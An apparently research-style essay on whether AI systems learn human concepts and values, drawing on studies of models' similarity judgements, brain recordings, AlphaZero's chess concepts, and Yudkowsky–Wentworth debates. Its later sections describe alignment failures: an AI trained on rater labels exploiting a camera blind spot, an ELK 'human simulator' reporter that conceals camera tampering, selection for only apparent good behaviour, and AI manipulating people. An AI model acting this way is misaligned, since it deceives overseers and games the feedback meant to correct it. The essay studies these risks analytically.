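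More capable models didn't always match people more closely. Among the open models, the match correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But GPT-5.4, which scores 90.9, matched people less closely than some open models with much lower scores. This one exception can't overturn the trend, but it suggests that an AI can keep improving without matching people more closely. FastText, another simple method for representing words, matched people unusually well for its size.

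Studdiford and colleagues couldn't test whether the composition of the training data, the most relevant factor, mattered, because developers rarely document it. They cited an earlier comparison of vision models, in which training data and objectives strongly predicted agreement with people while architecture and size had little effect.

### Brain recordings

Answers to questions depend on how someone asks them. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a network's activity with a person's recorded brain activity while both process the same picture or story. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue. For each block, researchers usually find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts the recording, then test it on new pictures or stories.

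In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models and Human Brain*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used vision models to predict people's brain responses to photographs. A person's brain responds slightly differently each time they see the same photograph, so no prediction can be perfect. In brain areas that respond strongly to bodies, the typical model reached about 60% of the best achievable score. Models that were better at classifying photographs also predicted brain responses better and were more similar to each other.

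The evidence for language is more mixed. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and found that larger language models generally predicted brain activity better. But a larger model also gives researchers more numbers to combine, which can improve the fit even if the model has learned nothing useful. In one of the reviewed studies, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, and the advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child to hear, did nearly as well as those trained on billions.

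*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts learned from text alone also correspond closely to brain activity, and concludes that important aspects of human concepts can be learned without direct experience of the world. This is good evidence that text contains those aspects, but it doesn't show whether they come from the environment or from the people who wrote the text.

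A network with a good brain score has information that the brain also uses, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But a network that stores only mixtures of the brain's categories could still score well, because the weighted sum would undo the mixing.

Brain recordings offer one way around the problem of human-made data. Earlier studies cited by Yu and colleagues found that networks trained to classify objects predict activity in the visual system of primates, including monkeys. Monkeys did not write the labels the networks learned from. But people still took the photographs, and monkeys inherited much of their visual system from ancestors shared with humans, so these findings are better evidence about primates than about minds in general.

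### Patterns that people can't see

Human labels can also teach a network things that no human knows. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*:

1. They took a labelled photograph, say of a dog, and changed its pixels very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat. To a person it still looked like a dog.
2. They labelled the altered photograph "cat".
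3. They did this for a whole set of training photographs, choosing each new label at random.
4. They trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

The labels on the altered photographs would look shuffled to anyone, but the new network still classified about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned to do this from the faint patterns in the altered pixels, so these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats and help to identify them.

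This is some of the best evidence against premise 3. The patterns predict the labels, and a network will use them if it can, but people have no concept of them. A supporter of the premise could reply that the patterns occur only in small sets of photographs and would be useless to a system that had to recognise a cat from every angle and distance. Networks that Fort and colleagues trained on several resolutions at once relied less on such patterns, which supports this reply. An AI with broad experience may therefore depend on them less, but nobody has shown that it would stop using them.

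### Does the agreement come from the world or from the authors?

Today's models agree with people on broad categories. This may be because dogs, for example, share so many features that any capable learner would group them together, in which case people and models both found the category in the world. Or the models may have copied the category from people, whose books, captions and photo collections already treat dogs as a group. Both explanations predict that a language model will have the concept "dog", so we can't decide between them by showing that it does.

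The constellation Orion is an example of a concept that a model could learn entirely from human writing. Its stars lie at very different distances from Earth, and people see them as a hunter only by convention. An astronomer on a planet around another star would have no reason to group them. Any good language model can describe Orion because people have written about it for thousands of years.

The two explanations can also both be true. People write "dog" near "bark" because dogs bark, so text carries information about the world as well as about its authors. Research that Xu and colleagues cite found that people born with little or no sight can represent colours much as sighted people do, presumably because they learn about them from language. A concept learned from other people's words is still shared, even though the reason for sharing it is different.

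To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change or remove the human source of the training data while keeping the world the same. They could train a model on text from a culture with unfamiliar categories and check whether it adopts them, or train a model without human-made data. None of the comparisons with human judgements above does either.

A practical engineer might say that the origin of the concepts doesn't matter. The people who build advanced AI will train it on human-made text and photographs, because these are their richest source of data. If such training reliably produces human concepts, designers can use them whether or not an alien would share them.

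This argument works well for today's systems, but accepting it means abandoning most of the natural abstraction hypothesis. If AI systems share human categories because people wrote their training data, and not because of how the world is structured, the agreement depends on the choice of data, which developers can change. It could weaken in a system that learned mainly from simulations, scientific instruments or its own trial and error. There would also be no reason to expect agreement where the system goes beyond what people know, because no one has written about those things.

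Studdiford and colleagues provide limited evidence about what happens when training relies less on human examples. They compared published versions of a few model families from several stages of training. Agreement with people rose when developers trained a model to imitate good answers, and again when they trained it on preferences between answers. It changed much less when they rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics, and that stage didn't undo the human-like concepts. But there were few such versions to compare, and every model had first learned from an enormous amount of human text.

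### Chess without human games

Chess provides a cleaner test, because a program can learn to play it without seeing any human games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and played against itself until it was far stronger than any person. If human chess concepts exist only because players teach them to each other, AlphaZero should not have learned them.

Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used simple probes to look for these concepts in AlphaZero, which had no human games to learn from. They took numerical versions of ideas such as king safety mostly from Stockfish, a chess program whose evaluation rules people had written. The probes could detect many of these concepts in AlphaZero's activity, and could do so better as its training progressed. AlphaZero's relative piece values also came close to those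 that people teach beginners, in which a rook is worth about five pawns.

AlphaZero also learned things that experts didn't know. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts that human games seemed to lack. They kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, since these were more likely to be teachable to people. They tested four top grandmasters on positions that illustrated the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them again on new positions. All four did better the second time. Four players is a very small sample, and practice may explain part of the improvement.

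These results fit the universality claim that Chan and colleagues describe, which covers the concepts minds can learn as well as those they start with. They are also the strongest evidence here that shared concepts don't require human-made data. They don't show that all of AlphaZero's concepts were teachable, because Schut and colleagues discarded those that their weaker network couldn't learn.

By contrast, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, concluded that the layers which produce another program's strong play had drifted towards "alien representations". The program is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching through possible continuations. They probed it for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight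 is hard to drive away. Their best probe detected the concepts with about 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained this program on positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a website where people play each other, rather than by self-play. It learned to predict the chess program Stockfish 16's estimates of how good each legal move was. Because the positions came from human games, its loss of human concepts isn't evidence about what an AI would learn without human data. It also isn't a fair test of what human data teaches, because the program never had to imitate a human move.

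Another, more ordinary explanation for the fall in accuracy is that the last layers have to produce the program's output. Once the program has used the fact that a knight has a good outpost, it no longer needs to keep that fact in a form a probe can read. High accuracy in the early layers may also be weak evidence that the program has learned a concept, because those layers still contain something close to the raw board, from which a probe could work out whether one side's pawns have advanced. Testing the same probes on an untrained network would show how much of the 80–85% accuracy is due to learning.

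Lomasov and colleagues also tested positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so players can't rely on memorised openings. When they trained the probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, accuracy fell by 1 to 12 percentage points, averaging about 8. They took this as a sign that the program had memorised patterns instead of understanding the concepts. But the probes had also been trained only on ordinary chess, and different experts had labelled the two sets of positions, so the program may not be responsible for the whole drop.

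A probe that combined the activity at every point in the network's input did worse than the simpler ones, usually by at least 10 percentage points. With only 1,500 labelled positions and about 81,000 numbers describing each, a flexible probe can easily learn chance patterns in its training examples. So the study can't rule out that the later layers still had the concepts in a form these probes missed. To find out whether the program used a concept, Lomasov and colleagues would also have to intervene on its activity.

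Even AlphaZero's success may not extend far beyond chess. The rules gave it the same pieces, squares and goal as a human player, which removes most of the ways two minds could divide up the world differently. On a street, an AI isn't given a set of objects in advance, and it may have no reason to share the pedestrians' goals.

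## Are concepts about humans, including what people value, learnable from the environment?

According to premise 4, an AI that has to predict people, such as one that watches a street, will learn concepts about them. An AI that learns chess by playing against itself never has to make such predictions. The premise has two versions, because people can reveal their concepts to a predictor in two ways.

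One version treats people as objects, like trees. After watching a few hundred pedestrians, an AI can predict that the next one will probably walk at about five kilometres an hour, keep clear of moving cars and turn towards a loud noise. The concept "human" is useful because it summarises what an AI can learn about one person by observing others.

The other version starts from the fact that people's concepts cause what they say and do. The woman at the kerb lets the number 12 go by and steps forward for the number 38 because she thinks of the 38 as her bus. The two buses are otherwise identical, so an AI that predicts her well has to represent something about how she classifies them.

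This works even if her classification is a poor one. In the 1770s, many chemists thought that burning things released a substance they called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. An AI wouldn't need the concept to predict fires, but it would struggle to predict those chemists' letters without it. An AI could therefore learn a human concept from people's behaviour even if premise 3 were false for that concept. But it might learn "phlogiston" only as something other people believe in.

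### From "human" to "human values"

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth relied on the version about objects. The concept "human" contains a lot of information, which he expected to divide roughly into parts, one of which would be human values. He based his 70% estimate largely on trained networks having already formed simple representations of many other complicated things. His largest doubt was about how to treat the properties of a natural abstraction, as opposed to the abstraction itself.

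This doubt was reasonable. You can measure how a tree branches without knowing anything else about it, but a person's values affect her behaviour only in combination with her beliefs, habits and skills. Someone who walks past a beggar may be mean, may think money would harm him, or may not have seen him. An AI could predict behaviour well by tracking some mixture of these causes without representing values separately.

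Wentworth later distinguished people's values from the things they value. Friendship, forests and freedom from pain are things people value, while someone's values also include how much of one she would give up for another. He gave at least an 85% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and covers the things people value. He was less certain about values themselves, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures. He also said that his 70% estimate had referred to the things people value, although the 2020 post gives it as the chance of a simple representation of "human values".

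Cultural disagreement is evidence against a single set of human values, but it suggests that people share many of the concepts they use to state their values. Two people can't argue about how much liberty to trade for security unless both have some concept of liberty. This doesn't show that an AI would share these concepts too, because the people who share them all have human brains.

The distinction also matters for instructions. To understand "keep the pedestrians safe", an AI mainly needs the concepts "pedestrian" and "safe". To understand "do whatever is best for the pedestrians", it also needs to know how they would weigh safety against getting to work on time.

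### Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

Yudkowsky explained his view of shared concepts in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expects different amounts of overlap for different kinds of concept:

- Concepts for predicting the natural world should overlap noticeably. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI.
- Concepts tied to action should overlap less. "Chair" is a plausible example, because it groups objects by whether a human body can sit on them.
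- Reflective concepts should overlap least. An AI may have no concept of "easy to understand" at all, because "easiness isn't in the environment" and the AI has nothing like human effort. It might instead classify problems by how they respond to seven kinds of method, or only by whether it can predict them.

He conceded that "easy to understand" might be a general enough concept to have a counterpart in an AI. But he described both human values and corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective. If he is right, the overlap is smallest for the concepts that alignment researchers need most.

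As one commenter noted, this is a much milder position than his 2022 claim that AI is "utterly alien". *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* takes a different view. It predicts that concepts in physics will become alien as AI advances, because people keep replacing their own physical concepts with better ones. It predicts that "dog" will last, since there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. Both views could be right about electrons if an AI starts with roughly our concept and later replaces it.

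Another commenter replied that human values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does everything that human behaviour strongly affects. An AI that predicts traffic, prices or conversations must therefore represent some of what goes on inside people. Modelling a person as pursuing goals takes less computation than modelling her neurons, so the commenter expected an efficient predictor to represent values as fairly explicit variables. The commenter expected the same, with less confidence, of the values people would reach after more thought. Someone who watches a young cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will care about as an adult.

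The two sides are partly talking about different things. When you call a text easy, you usually mean that you need little effort to understand it. The effort an AI needs might be completely different, or an AI might have nothing equivalent to effort. But the effort a typical reader needs is a fact about the environment, because readers are part of it. It shows in how fast people read, how often they go back a line, how well they answer questions afterwards and what they complain about in reviews.

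So Yudkowsky is right that easiness isn't in the text, and the commenter is right that a predictor can find it by observing readers. But this takes more work for an AI than for a person, who can try reading the text herself. The AI has to build a model of a reader, and will do so only if its tasks depend on how readers react. The tasks of a language model trained on textbooks and on questions from confused students do depend on this, but those of an AI that controls a chemical plant may not.

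One reader asked whether two people would have the same problem, since their brains also differ. Another answered that people's brains share roughly the same design, so their reflective concepts differ less. People can also learn about minds that differ from their own. A teacher who has always read easily can learn from a dyslexic pupil's mistakes which pages he will find hard. Her own sense of what is easy would mislead her, so she has to rely on evidence about him.

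### Apples, marriages and goodness

Neither side has much trouble with the concept "apple". An AI could learn it from recordings of an orchard with no people in them, because the fruit's shape, smell, seeds and chemistry occur together. People's habits matter only in borderline cases, such as whether a crab apple counts.

In the discussion, one list of concepts that aren't reflective included "marriage", along with "apple" and "gluon". A reader objected to "marriage" because people give different weight to religion, law and custom. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say a couple had never been married, while the reader would say they had. But most marriages are easy to recognise, because registers, rings, photographs and the couple's friends provide evidence of them. To handle the disputed cases, an AI would have to learn whose rules a speaker follows. It could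 learn the priest's rules from him, because they determine what he says about many couples.

There are no written rules for what counts as "easy to understand", but an AI can learn the concept by working out which reader the speaker has in mind. A chemist who calls a paper easy to understand probably doesn't mean that a child could understand it.

"Good" is harder, because naming a particular mind doesn't settle what the word means. If "euthanasia is good" just meant "I approve of euthanasia", someone who disapproved of it could still accept the speaker's sentence as true. But she would normally reject it, so she and the speaker seem to be disagreeing about something other than their own reactions. An AI could learn what each of them approves of now, what each would approve of after more thought, and what most people in their country approve of. Knowing all of these would help it predict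 people better, but predicting well wouldn't show which of them, if any, is goodness.

Another commenter gave two reasons for calling human values reflective. People care about their own emotional states, such as pain and delight, and they usually want some control over their own futures. A robot whose only goal was to minimise the amount of blue in the universe would hardly need to refer to itself. Although these examples show that human values are about the people who hold them, outsiders may still be able to learn them, just as a vet can learn what causes a dog pain without feeling that pain.

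### Modelling a concept without using it

About a year and a half later, Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought an AI obviously wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does. But he suggested, without being confident, that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that models people. He thought the AI would use that concept very differently than people do, so people shouldn't assume it thinks like them just because it has the concept.

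A modern historian has a concept of phlogiston in this sense. She can say how an eighteenth-century chemist would have used it to explain a candle going out under a glass, but she doesn't use it to explain fire herself. Another commenter thought a powerful AI would hold human concepts in the same way, as part of its model of humans, because it would need different concepts for the world itself to make much better predictions than people do.

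Designers could perhaps still use a concept the AI represents in this way, but it may be less reliable. The historian's concept of fire has to work for every fire she meets, but her concept of phlogiston only has to match what the chemists said, so nothing would correct her about a case they never discussed. Likewise, an AI that models "good" to predict people's approval gets no feedback on situations that nobody has judged.

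*Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts* raises a related problem about how outsiders understand moral concepts. It describes imaginary Martians whose emotions differ from ours, and who sometimes run away screaming when a human does a particular kind of thing. People could list the actions that frighten the Martians, but if those actions had nothing else in common, the list wouldn't help predict the Martians' reaction to a new one. For that, people would have to model the Martians' emotions, even if they never felt anything similar. An AI might likewise have to model human emotions to apply "cruel" or "dignified" to new cases.

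Another commenter doubted that there is a single correct model of human concepts. A thermostat's ordinary behaviour fits equally well with wanting the room, only its own sensor, or the entire world to be at 20°C, and the commenter thought people would look similarly ambiguous to a superintelligent AI. The comparison is useful but overstated, because a thermostat can't tell you whether it would be satisfied if someone held a warm cloth against its sensor, whereas people can answer questions like that and constantly correct each other's interpretations. Their answers and corrections rule out many strange readings of what people want, though they can't settle cases about which people have no opinion.

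### What people say they value and what they do

The woman at the kerb gives only weak evidence of what she thinks about inheritance tax, but an AI can combine many pieces of it. Suppose she is equally likely to favour or oppose the tax, and each relevant thing she says or does points to her real view 60% of the time. One piece of evidence then provides only about 0.03 bits of information about her view. If the errors are independent, though, the majority among 65 pieces is right about 95% of the time. Two separate batches of 65 would each reveal her view fairly reliably, so her view would be redundantly encoded in the batches.

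The errors may well not be independent. If she always claims to support the tax because it sounds generous, then hearing more of her conversations will only make the AI more certain of the wrong answer. Her behaviour may suggest the opposite, for example if she pays an accountant to help her family avoid the tax. With enough data, the AI would learn both what she says she values and what her actions suggest she values, and these would conflict.

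A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought that this gap makes the idea of aligning AI with human values incoherent. The commenter who had defended explicit values replied that a good predictor would represent both kinds. People use their stated values to understand themselves, so these values affect what people do even when they don't live up to them. Someone who says she values fitness may buy a gym membership in January and stop going in March. To predict both, an AI needs to know about her ideal as well as her laziness. Similarly, it's easier to predict students' mistakes in a maths problem if you know the right answer.

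The objector accepted that a superintelligent AI would understand all this, but still worried that neither kind of value is consistent enough to guide an AI in circumstances very different from any that people have known. Learning could not remove this doubt, because it is about whether people have values of the required kind.

Inferring values from behaviour has a further difficulty, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) analysed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. Write a person's behaviour as

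π = *p*(*R*)

where *R* is what she wants and *p* is the way she turns wants into actions. Suppose someone loses every game of chess he plays. He may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play very well. Changing both *R* and *p* to their opposites leaves every move the same, so the moves can't distinguish the two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some badly wrong explanations are about as simple as the right one.

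People rarely have this difficulty with each other. They assume that a chess player who groans when he loses his queen wanted to keep it. An AI could learn this assumption too, because people's interpretations of each other are also part of the environment. When his friend says "bad luck", she reveals what she thinks he wanted. The AI could then represent the values that people would attribute to him, even though his behaviour doesn't prove that he holds them. This helps only where people agree, and they often disagree about whether an addict really wants the drug.

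### Could an AI with alien concepts read our books?

One commenter used the idea of alien concepts to argue that a truly alien AI would be less dangerous than Yudkowsky fears. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose no human concept translates into the AI's concepts.
2. The AI then can't learn about electrons from our books, because it can't understand the books or their equations.
3. It has to rediscover science by experiment, which could take decades or even centuries.
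4. It can't manipulate people effectively either, because it doesn't understand them.
5. If it does share enough concepts to learn our science, it can build on these until it understands our values.

Jilk (2017) argues in *Conceptual-Linguistic Superintelligence* that an AI could sustain a runaway increase in its own intelligence only if it had a faculty for concepts and language that works much like the human one.

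Step 4 is doubtful, because a manipulator doesn't need to share its victim's concepts. A cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to feed it, though the chick has no idea what a parent is. Wentworth's imaginary quantum-field simulator could also manipulate people without using any of their concepts.

Yudkowsky would reject step 5 because he thinks an AI could share our concept of an electron and still lack "easy to understand" or "good". A physics textbook contains phrases such as "it is easy to see that", but a reader can skip them and still follow the equations. So an AI that shares enough of our concepts to do physics isn't guaranteed to share enough for ethics. Step 5 is more convincing for a language model that has to predict novels, letters and arguments as well as textbooks, though such a model gets its concepts partly from human-made data.

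The philosophical source for this kind of argument is Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), which denies that two ways of thinking could be too different to translate between. To interpret a stranger's sentences, you have to work out both what she believes and what her words mean. You can start only by assuming that she is right about most ordinary things, such as whether it is raining. If no such interpretation worked, you would have no reason to think she was speaking a language at all.

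Hilary Putnam made a similar argument, which Sankey quotes in *In Defence of Untranslatability*. Putnam wrote that if we couldn't interpret an organism's noises at all, we would have no grounds for regarding it as a thinker or a speaker. Sankey defends the idea that some terms are untranslatable against both critics. One common reply is that people can learn a language without translating it into their own. Historians learned to use "phlogiston" by studying how chemists used it, even though modern chemistry has no equivalent term. McGinn argues instead, in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, that alien schemes might exist but we can't form the concept of one.

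Davidson's argument does little to settle what internal concepts an AI has, because it is about when we should count something as a speaker. The quantum-field simulator would count as one because its English would be perfect. An AI that never spoke could still have alien concepts and act on them. The argument also rules out only a total failure of translation, whereas Yudkowsky now expects a partial one.

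People may be able to close some of the partial gaps by learning the AI's concepts. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* discusses an AI that sorts data into a category that human language has no word for, and suggests that people might still learn the category from examples, as the chess grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's concepts. Examples wouldn't help with a category that depends on too many variables for anyone to hold in mind.

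### Emotion and animacy in language models

Yudkowsky's view suggests that language models should match people less well on concepts about feelings than on concepts about physical things. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) provides some evidence on this. In the study, 20 people and five language models rated each of 766 nouns and verbs from stories told in Mandarin on ten dimensions, including space, time, emotion, causality and animacy, which is roughly how alive something seems.

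The researchers ranked the models by estimated size, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1. On eight of the ten dimensions, the larger models' ratings agreed more closely with people's. They found no clear improvement on the other two, emotion and animacy.

This only partly fits Yudkowsky's ordering. Agreement also rose for socialness, attention and drive, which are about minds at least as much as animacy is. A lack of improvement doesn't show that agreement was poor, since a small model that already matched people well would leave little room for a larger one to do better. The statistical tests treated each pairing of a model with a human rater as a separate observation, so the 100 data points came from only five models. The newest of these, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025 and is far behind the best models today.

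Hong and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could explain what happens when one person understands another. They recorded a storyteller's brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, then recorded 22 people listening to the same stories. The analysis had three steps:

1. Estimate the part of the storyteller's brain activity that follows the ratings of the words.
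2. Use this part to predict the listeners' brain activity.
3. Compare the predictions based on human ratings alone with those based on human ratings plus one of a model's dimensions.

The human ratings and each model's ratings predicted the listeners' activity about equally well overall. To measure overlap, the researchers took the variation that the human ratings alone explained in step 3 and divided it by the variation that the human ratings and the model's dimension explained together. Larger models had more overlap on every dimension except emotion and causality, and emotion had the least overlap.

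Hong and colleagues attribute the gap in emotion to the models' lack of bodily and social experience. But low overlap on this measure means that a model's emotion ratings helped predict the listeners' brain activity in ways the human ratings didn't. It doesn't show that the model's ratings were worse. Completely useless ratings would add nothing to the prediction, so they would appear to overlap fully. Emotion was also the only dimension that ran from very negative to very positive, so "terror" and "joy" were at opposite ends even though both are intense. This makes emotion hard to compare with the other dimensions.

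The models' ratings are also limited evidence, because a model can predict how people would rate "funeral" without using a concept of grief for anything else. In *Representation Engineering*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) gave a chat model short scenarios that would make a person feel one of six emotions, such as anger or fear, and found a distinct pattern of internal activity for each. When they strengthened the pattern for happiness, the model became more willing to comply with harmful requests. The pattern therefore affected the model's behaviour, which ratings alone couldn't have shown. This doesn't show that the model felt happy, because it could have been imitating how a cheerful person writes.

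Patrick Schramowski and colleagues (2022) found a similar result for moral concepts in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do*. In the language model BERT, one direction in the internal activity ran roughly from actions people think you shouldn't do to actions they think you should, and positions along it correlated with volunteers' moral judgements. This is good evidence that text about people contains a simple summary of what they approve of, and that a network will learn it. But a single scale from bad to good can't represent why two people who both value honesty and kindness would disagree about whether to tell a dying man the truth.

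## If an AI has a human concept, can its designers make it act on that concept?

The moral direction in BERT's activity affects what BERT does only if something uses it. To benefit from such a concept, designers have to make an AI's goal or instructions refer to it. Alignment researchers call this pointing to the concept.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* describes what designers could do if they could read and edit an AI's world model, even if its plans and goals remained unreadable. They could:

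- fine-tune the AI to aim at "the pedestrians are safe" instead of something easier to measure, such as the number of ambulance calls;
- keep only the world model, and train a new decision-making system that uses its concepts;
- make the AI translate each instruction into its own concepts in the way the speaker meant it;
- study the world model for new knowledge, with nothing acting on it.

All of this requires the AI to store its concepts in a consistent form, and the post mentions some evidence that it may not. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when the subject was Rome. The post predicts that more capable systems will store such facts more consistently.

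In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes what would happen if human concepts had no faithful translation into an AI's concepts. The AI could not understand any instruction as the speaker meant it. Interpretability tools would find only rough correlates of human concepts, and these would break down in new situations. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would want to keep whatever fitted its own version of "human", and might replace people with something that fitted equally well and needed fewer resources. Corrigibility would be possible only if the concept were natural enough to survive translation into a very alien mind, and Yudkowsky counts it among the reflective concepts. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable in such a world, and he gives a 10–20% chance that we live in one.

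He admits that this version is oversimplified, because a translation might exist but be extremely long. The designers have to supply the information in the translation. A yes-or-no label provides at most 1 bit, so specifying a translation a million bits long would take at least a million labels.

Yudkowsky replied that he also doubts that machine learning can reliably point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even when a short translation exists. He guessed that more of the disagreement was about this. But Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He hopes for other techniques, such as finding the process inside an AI that searches for plans and giving that process a new target.

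### Two explanations of the same labels

The obvious way to point to a concept is to give examples. A commenter on *Alignment By Default* imagines a stranger who doesn't speak your language and points to two power outlets. You would assume he meant outlets, not "places that one should avoid touching with a screwdriver". If an AI has the same natural concepts, a few labelled examples might work equally well.

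However, an AI trained on labels can learn to predict what people wrote down instead of the concept they were asked to label. Suppose raters watch clips from the street camera and label each one "safe" or "unsafe". The AI trains on the first three clips below and sees the fourth only later.

| Clip | Is everyone safe? | Would a rater say so? |
|---|---|---|
| Cars wait while a woman crosses | Yes | Yes |
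| A man steps out and a van hits him | No | No |
| A cyclist stops well short of a child | Yes | Yes |
| A lorry blocks the camera, and a car hits someone behind it | No | Yes |

Both explanations match every training label but imply different labels for the fourth clip. If the AI had learned to predict the raters' labels and controlled the traffic lights, it would give a high score to any plan that kept lorries in front of the camera.

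In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth proposes starting with an AI that has already formed a simple representation of human values by learning to predict the world, then training it on rather bad labels. If the labels are noisy enough, the AI can't learn the details of how people produced them, so it does best by using its existing concept of human values.

Suppose there are 1,000 clips, half of them dangerous, and in ten of the dangerous ones the danger is out of shot. Picking out "safe" from the AI's existing concepts takes 20 bits, and building a model of the raters and their camera takes 50. Assume that training settles on whichever explanation gains the most in fit after subtracting the bits it requires.

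| Labels that raters get wrong at random | Gain from using "safe" instead of guessing | Further gain from modelling the raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 675 bits | 38 bits | The AI models the raters |
| 30% | 114 bits | 5 bits | The AI uses "safe" |
| 45% | 7 bits | 0.3 bits | The AI learns neither |

Modelling the raters takes 30 bits more than using "safe", so it is worthwhile only when the labels are accurate enough to expose the raters' blind spot. At 45% noise, the labels don't even contain the 20 bits needed to single out "safe". Wentworth calls the range between these two noise levels a window and warns that it may not exist. In this example, the window also closes as the data grow. With 10,000 clips and 30% noise, the further gain from modelling the raters rises to about 49 bits, more than the extra 30 required, so the AI switches to modelling them.

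Premise 4 makes the problem worse. Raters are people, so an AI that has learned to predict people may already represent what a rater would say. Modelling the raters would then be only slightly more complex than using "safe", and a few bits of evidence would be enough to favour it. The argument that an AI will have a concept of human values is also a reason to expect it to have a concept of what raters would say.

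In 2020, Wentworth estimated that this route had a 10–20% chance of working if the AI represents human values simply. He gave that condition a 70% chance, which implies an overall chance of 7–14%. His own overall estimate was about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These estimates were his judgement and were not calculated from data. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would keep whichever systems seemed to behave well, and so select for the appearance of good behaviour.

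The commenter with the power outlets thought 10% was much too high, partly because it is unclear what the examples should be examples of. If "human values" means what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, the commenter wouldn't recognise ten examples of it. If it means whatever people use the phrase for, a language model already has the concept, but the concept is full of contradictions. An AI that maximised it might produce many displays of virtue that do little good.

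### An AI that reports what a human would say

Designers might avoid some of these difficulties by asking the AI what it knows and making the decisions themselves. But *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains that the same ambiguity arises in the AI's answers.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after various sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video people like. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video still seems to show the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the swap or the tampering somehow. The designers therefore train an extra part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions such as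 "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Two reporters would do equally well in that training:

- The direct translator looks up what the AI has worked out about the room and puts it in human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would believe, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers when the AI tampers with the camera in a way that no person would notice. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who supplied the training answers made any mistakes, the human simulator would fit those answers better because it would copy the mistakes.

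A shared concept doesn't prevent this. Christiano and colleagues suppose the AI records what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. The AI could easily translate between the two by finding the diamond's coordinates and checking which of these places contains them. The human simulator never performs that translation, although it could.

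Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case. They didn't claim that ordinary training would produce the human simulator, but they had no argument that it wouldn't. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so designers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the two situations.

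### When the situation is new

Even if the designers make an AI act on the concept it uses to predict people, that concept may have no clear meaning when there are no people to predict. If "unsafe" refers to whatever makes people on the street flinch or shout, an empty street is safe, and the AI could best ensure safety by closing the street permanently. If it refers to what people would say if they were shown the situation, it still applies to an empty street, but no observation will correct a wrong answer. An AI choosing where to bury nuclear waste has to consider people who will live nearby in ten thousand years, and it has no data from them.

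A very capable AI may also find options that human concepts don't fit. People can't give an example of an option they could never have thought of, so Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines that ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters in huge farms and release them beside the ants. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, the humans can lead infected ants away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

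In a third story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since ants that could understand such travel would no longer be like ants.

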